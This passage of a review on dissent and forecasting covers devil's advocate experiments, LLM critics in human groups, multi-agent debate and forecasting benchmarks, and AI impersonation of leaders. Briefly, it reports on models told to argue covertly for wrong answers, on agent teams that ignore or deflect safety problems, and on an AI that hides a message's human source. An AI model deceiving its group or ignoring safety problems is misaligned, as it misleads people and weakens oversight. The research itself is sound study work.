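| Correlation between errors | Left after averaging 2 | Left after averaging 5 | Left after averaging very many | How much larger a second person's typical error can be before averaging does harm |
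|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% | 5% |

Two people whose errors are independent are therefore better than any number of people whose errors correlate at 0.8. An agency that wants a second opinion gains more from one person with different sources and training than from five colleagues who work in the same office and read the same reports.

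In the last column, people can differ in accuracy. A newcomer whose errors are independent of the expert's can be much less accurate than the expert and still improve a simple average of their two estimates, but a colleague who makes nearly the same mistakes as the expert must be nearly as accurate to improve it.

An assigned dissenter violates the other assumption, because the role biases the estimate. Suppose an analyst's forecasts have no bias and a typical error of 10 percentage points, which gives a mean squared error of 100. A devil's advocate has independent random errors of the same size but also deliberately estimates 20 points too low. Averaging their numbers reduces the random part of the squared error to 50 but makes every forecast 10 points too low, which adds 10², or 100. The average therefore has a mean squared error of 150, which is worse than the analyst's 100 alone.

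If the analyst was instead already 20 points too high, the analyst's average squared error is 100 + 20², or 500. Averaging in the advocate's number cancels the bias and reduces the error to 50. A slanted advocate helps when the analyst has a real bias of about the same size in the opposite direction, but an organisation that knew the size of its bias could subtract it without an advocate.

This arithmetic does not account for Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' finding that disagreement can bring out facts and change what everyone believes.

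### From student groups to national estimates

Most participants in these experiments were students who worked for less than two hours on an invented problem. They had no careers to protect and would not have to work with the dissenter the next day. Dissenting from a National Intelligence Estimate is risky for an officer. That risk could make colleagues take the dissent more seriously, or it could keep the officer quiet. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that dissent is useless if nobody voices it, and the experiments made sure that people voiced it.

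The researchers had also told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had enough information to find out which. Analysts never have that assurance. When they judge a foreign leader's intentions, they may lack the crucial fact altogether, and they cannot get it through more discussion.

The hidden profile is realistic in one respect, because agencies hold different pieces of a problem. In Israel in 2023, for example, nobody combined the sergeant's evidence about Hamas with the devil's advocate unit's access to the leadership. The experiments suggest that people who agree too early are especially likely not to mention such facts. This is probably as true of officials as of students, but the percentages don't apply to agencies, because they depend on how the researchers distributed the facts.

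There is moderately good evidence that sincere dissent affects people's thinking and information search more than assigned dissent does, and the result for information search also holds for managers. The evidence for an effect on accuracy is much weaker, because none of these experiments presented the same objection as both sincere and assigned on a question with a correct answer. An agency could do this with old classified questions whose answers are now known. It would have an analyst who really held the minority view write the case for it, then tell a randomly chosen half of the readers that the writer believed it. It would tell the other half that the writer believed it and had also been assigned to argue for it. Any difference in forecast accuracy between the two groups would come from the assignment alone.

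## Experiments in which an AI argues against a human group

Playing devil's advocate is awkward for people, who may not believe what they have to argue and may annoy their colleagues by arguing it. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which studies disagreement between an AI agent and a novice interaction designer, cites people's difficulty with the role as a reason to use a model instead. But the model's dissent is still assigned, and in Nemeth's experiments assigned dissent stimulated less original thinking than sincere dissent. Since 2024, several teams have tested models in this role on live groups.

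### How the systems work

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which strangers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) are South Korean studies that used staged company decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hiring problem. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a trial of a related tool in a student assembly on campus policy.

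| Task | When the model speaks | What it receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, one-off critic | Once, before the group talks | The defendant's profile and the prediction to oppose | Three critiques of under 20 words each |
| Reoffending, interactive critic | After a member argues for the opposed side | The same, plus the discussion so far | One or two sentences of challenge |
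| Company decisions | After about every eight messages | A summary of the group's prevailing view | Some agreement, then a gentle objection or question |
| Hiring | When it rates the need above 70 out of 100 | The chat, and the kinds of fact that members hold | Reasons for a rival candidate, in up to 75 words |
| Campus policy | When a facilitator opens the tool | A transcript of the discussion | First-person views of three invented stakeholders |

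When somebody posts a message, the interactive critic first classifies it as analysis, a question or neither. If the message is analysis, the critic checks whether the writer supports the side it has to oppose, and writes a challenge only if they do. This keeps it from interrupting people who already disagree with that side.

The hiring system can intervene in more ways. After each new message, the model scores how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The score for devil's advocacy rises when members agree quickly without objections, and falls if they already disagree or have just heard a challenge.

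Most of these systems need information about which way the group is leaning. Chiang and colleagues gave some of their critics each member's first prediction, while the Korean and hiring systems infer the consensus from the chat. Such a model may change its position whenever the group does. Some of the Korean participants noticed such shifts and found the AI less credible as a result.

The systems also differ in whether they mainly ask questions or make assertions, but none of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

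### Criticising a weak adviser

In the reoffending experiment, groups, usually of three people, saw a defendant's age, race, criminal record and current charge. Each member made a prediction. The group then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and voted.

The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right in 37.5 percent of the cases involving such defendants and 62.5 percent of the others. These defendants made up a quarter of each group's cases, so RiskComp was right about 56 percent of the time overall.

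The experiment had 120 groups in five conditions. One had no critic. In the other four, a critic opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either spoke once or joined in the discussion.

Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably at most 7 percentage points, or about half a case out of the eight each group judged. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four critics had any effect, at least one would differ this much from the control group up to 19 percent of the time, so the finding needs repeating.

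Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect. But the difference between criticising RiskComp and criticising the majority was not significant either (p = 0.064), so the evidence that the target matters is only suggestive. Chiang and colleagues think the critics may have argued too weakly to persuade a majority, or may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. RiskComp was also easy to criticise because it was wrong so often.

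The gain came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the defendants RiskComp judged least accurately. The researchers had told the critic what RiskComp predicted but nothing about the data RiskComp was trained on. One critic asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but it could not tell the group which predictions to distrust.

The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest of any condition. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people in the control groups did. A manager who chose among these critics by participants' ratings of their own performance would have rejected the one whose groups were most accurate.

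### More agreement in a hiring decision

Córdova and colleagues used a hidden-profile task, in which group members must combine their separate facts to find the best option. In each group, three strangers chose among three candidates for a faculty job. Candidate A had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but each member saw only six of the ten ratings for each candidate. Each member's ratings favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group began with a reason to prefer A.

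Some groups had no help. In others, each member had a private AI assistant, or the whole group shared one. The model received only what people typed, not the ratings. A group succeeded if all three members voted for A, and everyone knew that this would earn them a bonus.

| Result (out of 46 groups each) | No AI | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
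| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

(The researchers report the first row directly. The other two follow from the odds ratios they give for unanimous votes.)

Success rose 24 points, from 33 percent to 57 percent, and the plausible range for the gain is about 7 to 41 points. This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system that includes a devil's advocate can help a group reach a correct decision.

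However, the table shows that most of the improvement came from fewer split votes. Among groups that agreed, 65 percent chose the best candidate without the AI and 69 percent with it. The devil's advocate was supposed to prevent premature agreement, but the system as a whole produced more agreement. A few more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate, though chance could easily explain that increase.

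More agreement is useful to a hiring committee that has to appoint somebody, but less useful to a minister who needs to know that one agency in six disagrees, because that disagreement is a warning.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the devil's advocate. Nearly every participant saw a summary of the discussion, but only 56 percent of those with private assistants and 76 percent of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. Both kinds of assistant did equally well, so there is no sign that more exposure to the advocate helped. The shared assistant's instructions also listed which member knew about teaching, which about funding and so on, and few real committees could supply such a list.

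*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. As in the hiring experiment, the relevant facts were divided among the members. An AI facilitator made groups share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The two experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so it is hard to say why only one found a benefit. In both, groups left some facts unshared. In the hiring experiment, six facts about the best candidate were each known to only one member. Groups with a shared AI assistant mentioned an average of 2.3 of them, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

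### One junior and three seniors

The two Korean studies, unlike the hiring experiment, addressed the problem that a dissenter may have less power than everyone else. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", chosen at random. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice. Seniors would also decide whether the junior got a bonus, although everyone was eventually paid the same. Each group decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire, with AI help on only one of the two decisions.

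In the 2025 study, 48 people in 12 groups received AI counterarguments about every eight messages. On a 7-point scale, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained the most, from 3.92 to 4.68 on the process and from 4.08 to 4.96 on the outcome. Their psychological safety, meaning how comfortable they felt expressing opinions, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but chance could explain that increase.

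Lee and colleagues also concluded from interviews that the AI made the atmosphere more flexible. One junior participant was relieved not to be the only person with a different opinion, while one senior participant said the AI was useful at first but became easier to ignore.

The 2026 study had 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups received counterarguments as before. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI kept adding its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell which messages came from the junior. The seniors did not know about this channel.

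| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus secret messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The channel was meant to protect juniors, but those who had it felt less safe and more marginalised. They typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but they sent no more messages. The difference in typing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the channel increased participation.

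The interviews suggest why the channel failed. Seniors knew that the messages came from an AI, and some ignored them for that reason. Juniors lost nothing when the group ignored one of the AI's ordinary counterarguments, but a junior who had written the message saw the group dismiss a real opinion. One junior had expected the idea to get more recognition if it came from the AI and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then.

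The channel also made sincere dissent look like assigned dissent. The seniors got the junior's argument but did not learn that a member of their group believed it, and that fact would have been useful evidence. If Lee and colleagues had labeled the message as an anonymous member's view, the seniors would probably have guessed who wrote it, because the group had four members and only one junior.

The 2026 study probably includes the 2025 groups. Both studies report the same average and spread for juniors' sense of safety with counterarguments, and they quote nearly identical interview remarks. They should not count as independent evidence that AI counterarguments raise satisfaction. The results for the secret channel come from only 12 juniors, and in a real organisation the seniors would soon learn that it existed.

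Neither study measured whether the groups made better decisions. The tasks had no correct answer, and participants rated only their satisfaction and how valid the outcome seemed. In the 2026 study, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The reoffending experiment is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy.

### Adding people who are not in the room

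A group can also miss an objection because the people affected by its decision are absent. Fulay and Roy had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to play such people convincingly, so they built a tool to do it. They tested it with 19 student volunteers who were discussing how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The volunteers were already committed to the cause.

The students spent half an hour in groups of four or five drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed the conversation. The model then invented three people whom the policies might affect but whose views were missing, each with a job, income, political leaning and life story. At least one had to care little about sustainability. The students chose one and read what that person disagreed with and thought was missing. The tool could also suggest a question for that person to ask the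 panel.

One invented character was a small business owner who worried that green policies would raise his costs. Two groups then proposed questions about the effect on small businesses, in wording close to the tool's. This is better evidence of influence than the survey because it shows what the students did with the idea. But they might have thought of small businesses themselves in another half hour, and there was no comparison group to check this. The students rejected most of the tool's questions, finding some too general or similar to their own.

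The students strongly agreed that the tool started discussion about missing perspectives. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them after the assembly than before it. But they had spent the day in other discussions too, so Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the tool.

One student warned that such a tool could become "a poor substitute" for inviting a wider range of people, and suggested that it list missing points without inventing characters to make them. Other students liked the characters' life stories, which made the concerns feel real. A list might lead the group to check each point, while a sympathetic character may persuade people that a real group holds the view. The researchers did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the portrayals were accurate.

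### When the group is already right

Like a human dissenter, a model that can talk a group out of a mistake may also talk it out of a correct answer. Suppose a group is right with probability *p* before it hears an objection. The objection leads it to correct a wrong answer with probability *w* and to abandon a right one with probability *r*. The change in the group's accuracy is

(1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*,

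which is positive only if *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

| How often the group is right at first | How many times likelier the objection must be to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 56% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |

The first row describes a group that copied RiskComp. Even a critic barely better than chance at telling good predictions from bad ones could help such a group, but a critic would have to be far more selective to help experienced analysts who are right 95 percent of the time.

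More persuasive writing does not solve this problem. If a better writing style doubles both *w* and *r*, it doubles the benefit of a selective critic but also the harm of an unselective one. The critic needs arguments that are stronger when the group is wrong, which usually means arguments based on evidence people can check.

The reoffending experiment offers some direct evidence about this danger, because the critic argued for the wrong answer whenever RiskComp was right. Chiang and colleagues report only one change in how often groups followed correct predictions, a small increase with the one-off critic that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). So there was no sign that the critics led groups to reject good advice.

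That is only mildly reassuring about current systems, because the critics used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Their comments were sometimes repetitive or included questions that nobody had the facts to answer, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A newer model would be harder to dismiss. Chiang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model sometimes changed their views.

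The hiring experiment used the newer GPT-5, but its results combine the effect of the devil's advocate with that of the summaries and prompts, so they cannot show how often the devil's advocate turned a group against the best candidate. To measure that danger, researchers would have to start some groups with a correct consensus and others with a wrong one, then compare how many of each changed their minds. It would also help to ask for probabilities. None of these experiments asked for them, so none can show whether an AI critic improves a Brier score.

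A related experiment tested how individuals respond when AI advisers disagree with one another. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70 percent of the time, and a language model put its reasons into words.

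People did better with a small panel of advisers than with one, but with a larger panel they did no better still. When the advisers all agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

Unlike a devil's advocate, each adviser in that experiment reported its own prediction, so its disagreement was informative. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, make independent errors and choose between two initially equally likely answers. A unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70 percent of the time, so a user should be much less confident in it.

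Now suppose a designer replaces the third adviser with one that always opposes the other two. When the first two agree, they are right 84 percent of the time, and the third adviser's automatic objection does not by itself change this. A user who mistakes the objection for an independent opinion will lower the estimate to 70 percent. If the advisers share many errors, as models often do, the figures will differ, but the user will still be making a mistake.

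Labelling the objection as assigned would prevent this mistake, but it may also make people ignore good arguments. Several participants in the 2026 Korean study said they might have paid more attention to the AI's messages if they had thought a person wrote them. A designer who wants the AI to have more influence could therefore be tempted to hide the source. That would probably make bad objections more persuasive as well as good ones. Lee and colleagues advise against obscuring a message's source unless tests in the same setting show that it helps.

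## Tests of AI models that use structured techniques or debate forecasts

Experiments on AI and human groups are slow because every trial needs new people. Testing models on their own costs much less. Researchers can give models the methods that analysts learn or have several models debate the same question, changing one factor at a time, such as each model's role, the evidence it receives or which model is used.

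### Letting models choose a technique

*Before the Action* (2026) presents HypoArena, a benchmark that tests whether models can think of explanations worth investigating. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues built it from 988 finished documents, including accident reports, journal articles and companies' accounts of server failures. They used a language model to remove the conclusions and keep the facts. The model being tested reads the remaining facts and proposes one or more hypotheses, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it.

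Fifteen models attempted the cases both by answering directly and with a choice of 12 structured techniques. They could apply several techniques in a row, each building on the notes from the one before. The techniques came from a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson and included ACH, structured brainstorming and chronologies. HypoArena covers the step of generating hypotheses, which the trial with British analysts left out because it supplied them all.

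Many different answers to a case can be good, so Zhong and colleagues rated the models by comparing their answers. A language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared pairs of answers to the same case on criteria such as how well they fitted the facts and how many distinct explanations they covered. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever answer came first. A statistical model then turned the wins, ties and losses into ratings similar to chess ratings, starting from 1500.

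The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by 58. The best and worst models were 337 points apart when they answered directly. The effect was not consistently related to a model's strength (the correlation was −0.10). The second-weakest model, for example, lost 28 points.

Averages calculated from the published ratings show a clearer pattern by field.

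| Fields | Average change with techniques | Models that gained (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | −25 | 3 |
| Finance, IT failures, accidents | +25 | 11 |
| All six | 0 | 9 |

The techniques helped most models in the fields closest to intelligence work, where models could submit any number of hypotheses, but hurt most models in the scientific fields, where they submitted only one. This may be because the techniques are better for generating explanations than for choosing among them, although the fields also differ in other ways. Kimi K2.5 accounts for much of the gain, and without it the average in the second row falls to 16 points.

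Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' notes and noticed a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model works out several plausible explanations in its notes but leaves most of them out of its answer. They did not count how often this happened. It is probably not the main reason for Opus's decline, because Opus lost about 101 points in the scientific fields, where the answer had room for only one hypothesis, compared with 15 in the others. But it matters to anyone using such a tool to look for blind spots, because an explanation missing from the answer may be in the notes.

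The AI judge mostly agreed with human experts. When both judged the same 1,500 pairs of answers, they ranked about 95 percent of model pairs in the same order overall, but only about 77 percent in biomedicine. Both judged how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. A reference answer that Zhong and colleagues based on each document's real conclusions came only eighth of 31 entries, though it came first when the same judge scored each answer separately on a five-point scale. HypoArena therefore shows whether a technique makes an answer more convincing to an informed reader. It could also show whether techniques help models find the real cause of an accident, if researchers checked how often a model's hypotheses included the official finding.

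### Giving each forecaster different evidence

Forecasts are easier to score than hypotheses. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested a system called InfoDelphi. They named it after the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. InfoDelphi works in five steps:

1. Collect up to 20 documents about a yes-or-no question, all from before the outcome was known.
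2. Give the more relevant half to all three agents, which are copies of one model. Deal out the rest so that each document goes to only one agent.
3. Have each agent write down a probability and its reasons, citing documents.
4. Show each agent the others' reasons and the full text of the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. Each agent then forecasts again.
5. Average the three new probabilities and recalibrate the result.

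One question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November 2025. The two had already met in August, before the question opened. Two agents treated coverage of the August summit as enough to resolve the question and answered 97 percent. The third had documents that described the summit as past, with no further meeting scheduled, and answered 3 percent. After exchanging reasons, the agents gave 7, 4 and 8 percent. There was no second meeting, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been wrong.

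In the hidden-profile experiments, dividing the facts among people made a problem harder because they often failed to mention what only they knew. InfoDelphi avoids much of this difficulty by sharing the full text of every document an agent cites, but uncited documents stay with the agent that received them.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. Every method used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the same documents. In standard debate, three agents see all the documents and exchange reasons and probabilities.

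| Brier score (lower is better) | Polymarket, before recalibration | Polymarket, after | FutureX, before | FutureX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.215 |
| Standard debate | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.206 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.221 | 0.201 |

### How much of the gain comes from recalibration

The recalibration is a formula that corrects the model's tendency to overestimate the chance of a "yes". It moves every forecast towards 30 percent. Forecasts above 30 percent move half of the way and forecasts below it move a fifth of the way, so 70 percent becomes 50 and 10 percent becomes 14.

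This formula accounts for most of InfoDelphi's advantage over a single agent. On the Polymarket questions, the whole system improved the score from 0.194 to 0.158. Recalibrating the single agent's forecasts, without adding other agents, improved the score to 0.167, about three-quarters of the full gain. The share was almost the same on FutureX, which is a fairer test of the formula because Li and colleagues chose its numbers using the Polymarket questions.

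Deliberation added much less. On the Polymarket questions, InfoDelphi's agents scored 0.170 when they forecast only once and 0.165 after exchanging reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect of splitting the evidence is harder to isolate, because InfoDelphi differs from standard debate both in dividing the documents among agents and in hiding their probabilities from each other. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version in which every agent saw all the documents but not the others' probabilities. On the Polymarket questions, this version scored 0.165, the same as InfoDelphi, so hiding the probabilities alone worked as well as doing both. On FutureX, it scored 0.243, no better than standard debate, while InfoDelphi did better at 0.221. The FutureX result is the study's best evidence that giving agents different documents matters. But after both methods were recalibrated,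 InfoDelphi led standard debate by only 0.008 on one question set and 0.006 on the other, and neither lead was statistically significant.

All these forecasts were also fairly weak. Someone who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that turned out "yes", would have scored 0.178 on the Polymarket questions and 0.229 on FutureX. Before recalibration, only InfoDelphi beat this baseline. Nobody knows the exact share in advance, but past questions give a reasonable estimate, and an agency should check that any forecasting tool does better than using that estimate for every question.

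Giving the agents different evidence seems to help by keeping them from copying one another. When all three saw the same documents, a single exchange removed about three-quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated, so averaging their forecasts could improve accuracy very little. They stayed further apart when the documents were divided among them. Their initial disagreement came mostly from the documents rather than randomness in the model's output, since 72 percent remained when the researchers turned that randomness off.

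Dividing the documents among the agents cannot give them a fact that none of the documents contains. In one test, the agents had to forecast whether an American football team would trade a certain player before a deadline. They found no report of trade talks and settled on a 17 percent chance of a trade, but the team traded him.

### What debate changes when models know the same things

Instructions can make models sound more critical without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave 50 questions from international opinion surveys to committees of two or three models. Some committees used the same model for every member, and others mixed models from different developers. Before each reply, a member received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Members strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 percent of replies after friendly instructions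 and 10 to 19 percent after hostile ones. But members' final answers matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons.

Qian also tested something close to a devil's advocate by privately instructing one member to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member's replies leaned towards disagreement 76 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in ordinary debate. But that member changed its answer in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

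Members sometimes conceded to a peer that had just disagreed with them. When a member strongly agreed with the peer, it changed its answer in more than half of cases, but this happened in only 55 of about 2,000 exchanges. In one such case, the peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member's reasoning had left out. Qian recommends giving models different information or tools, but did not test this.

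These questions had no correct answers, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake. The members also usually agreed even without a friendly instruction, so they had little reason to change their opinions.

Debate can change models' answers a great deal when they can check the arguments. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three models logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The teams had to identify each character's type. Their majority answer was right on 17 percent of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69 percent afterwards. On the eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3 to 36 percent. These comparisons are with the models' first attempts, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again, one character at a time, rather than from the debate itself.

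The strength of the models mattered most in those puzzles. Mixing different models helped modestly when strong ones were present but could not make up for a team of weak ones, and extra rounds made little difference. Majorities were hard to overturn. The two best models corrected themselves 30 and 34 percent of the time when they were part of a wrong majority, and the weakest did so less than 4 percent of the time. A forecast about a foreign leader's plans offers far fewer chances to prove the majority wrong than a logic puzzle does.

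Mutual criticism also did not reliably make teams of AI agents safer in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which studied why teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Group chats did not reliably help either, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. The study was about safe conduct, not forecasting, but it suggests that making one agent responsible for finding problems may work better than telling every agent to criticise. The Dutch intelligence service's reviewers have a similar role. They are responsible for checking a report and may conclude that it is sound.

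### Weighing a member that is usually wrong

A group of models may include one that consistently gives bad answers, because it is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) proposes judging each member by its track record and ignoring how well it argues. The method records only which answers each member proposed, challenged or conceded. It estimates each member's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes.

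For a yes-or-no question, a member that has been right 75 percent of the time triples the odds of the answer it gives. A member that has been right only 20 percent of the time divides those odds by four, so its answer is evidence for the opposite one.

Stan and Napoletano tested councils of three models that judged whether claims were true. They told some members to argue for the most defensible wrong answer without revealing that they were doing so.

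| Correct answers on true-or-false claims | No adversary | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 57% | 37% |
| Votes weighted by track record | 76% | 81% | 89% |

The weighted council did better with adversaries than without them because a member that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right. A standard statistical method that used the same 25 questions did almost as well here, and did better on a set of multiple-choice questions. The track record therefore seems to matter more than the formula.

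Further discussion made the council easier to corrupt. With two adversaries, a simpler version of the method was right 93 percent of the time when it used only the members' first answers, but 74 percent when it used the whole debate, because the adversaries had talked the honest member out of correct answers. The method also fails if the adversary changes seats or behaves well until the track record is complete.

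Unlike these adversaries, a devil's advocate argues against the other members' answer whatever the truth is. If the other members are right 84 percent of the time when they agree, as in the earlier example of AI advisers, an advocate that always opposes them is right 16 percent of the time. The method would count the advocate's opposition as further evidence for their answer and wrongly raise its probability to about 97 percent. A designer should therefore leave the advocate's vote out of the calculation but let its arguments influence the other members.

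### How AI forecasters compare with people

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the combined forecasts of several models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a human crowd.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more recent test that replays the news one day at a time. It gave AI agents 330 questions about events from January to March 2026. The agents could search the news up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts every day. They had to think of the possible answers themselves, which is much harder than choosing between yes and no. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave the highest probability to the right answer on 25 percent of the questions. Several others put so much probability on wrong answers that they scored worse than if they had made no forecasts.

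Goel and colleagues could compare the agents with Polymarket prices, which reflect the combined views of many traders, on a few of the questions. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on some, including the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff, but well behind on others, including the Grammy awards and an election for one British parliamentary seat. It followed the market with a short delay on who would become Nepal's prime minister, partly because it could not read social media.

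This comparison with traders covers a handful of questions, and developers have released much stronger models since. The result is best read as a minimum for what AI forecasters can do in late 2026, and it doesn't show whether the best of them now beat expert human forecasters. An agency could test this by having its analysts and a current model forecast the same new questions, then comparing their Brier scores.

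FutureSim also found that agents failed to recover from poor starting forecasts. When every agent started with the weakest agent's forecasts, none reached even the score for making no forecasts over the three months, although they could see that they were doing badly. In another run, three copies of one model could see the group's average forecast. Their forecasts grew more similar, while those of copies that ran separately grew less similar. This happened even though the copies that saw the average had been told that useful forecasts that differed from it would score better.

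### Roles, evidence or models

In these tests, giving agents different evidence has the most support, though only moderate support. On FutureX, dividing the documents among the agents improved forecasts even with the same model and the same way of exchanging reasons. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the agents' probabilities worked just as well as dividing the documents. On both sets, recalibration reduced the remaining advantage to a size that chance could explain.

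Using different models comes second. It brought modest gains on logic puzzles, but in Qian's committees it changed members' statements more than their conclusions. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so three different models may provide much less than three independent opinions.

The evidence is weakest for assigned roles. An instruction to disagree reliably produced disagreement but changed few answers. The role that helped, the safety lead, was responsible for a task and did not have to take a side.

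No experiment has compared the effects of giving a panel's members different roles, different evidence and different models on the same questions. A study could do this with eight versions of the panel, one for each combination of shared or different roles, evidence and models. Each version should get the same recalibration, which in InfoDelphi improved forecasts more than deliberation did and needed no extra agents.

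## Whether AI portrayals match the people they stand for

An AI tool that argues against a forecast only needs good arguments, but one that speaks for a foreign leader or a political opponent must also portray that person accurately. It can fail to do so even when it writes fluently.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reprints the article. CIA analysts use spies' reports and public information to write profiles that predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot, which the agency developed over about two years, now helps with this work. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it.

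The article does not mention any test of the chatbot's accuracy. It also does not identify the leaders or the language model, or make clear whether the chatbot itself receives secret reports. A chatbot that has only a leader's speeches will mostly repeat the leader's public position, which may be a bluff. The article does not describe how analysts use the answers either. An analyst using the chatbot to rehearse questions before a meeting needs much less accuracy than one who bases a forecast on it.

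Little more has become public since. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The CIA does not appear to have published any test results for the chatbot, though it may have tested it privately.

### Convincing and wrong

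Analysts might trust a virtual leader because it sounds like the real one. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested how reliable this impression is. They had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the role of its politicians, journalists and other guests. A representative sample of 948 British people then rated the real answers and ChatGPT's.

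People found the invented answers more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and 0.22 when they saw both side by side. They still showed some discernment, giving lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong person. But they judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from what the person had really said, and that only about a third were similar. Invented answers that matched the real content were no more likely to seem authentic.

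ChatGPT was unsurprisingly more coherent than the real speakers, who were answering live on television. An analyst's sense that an answer sounds like the person is very weak evidence that the person would actually say it.

### Predicting decisions

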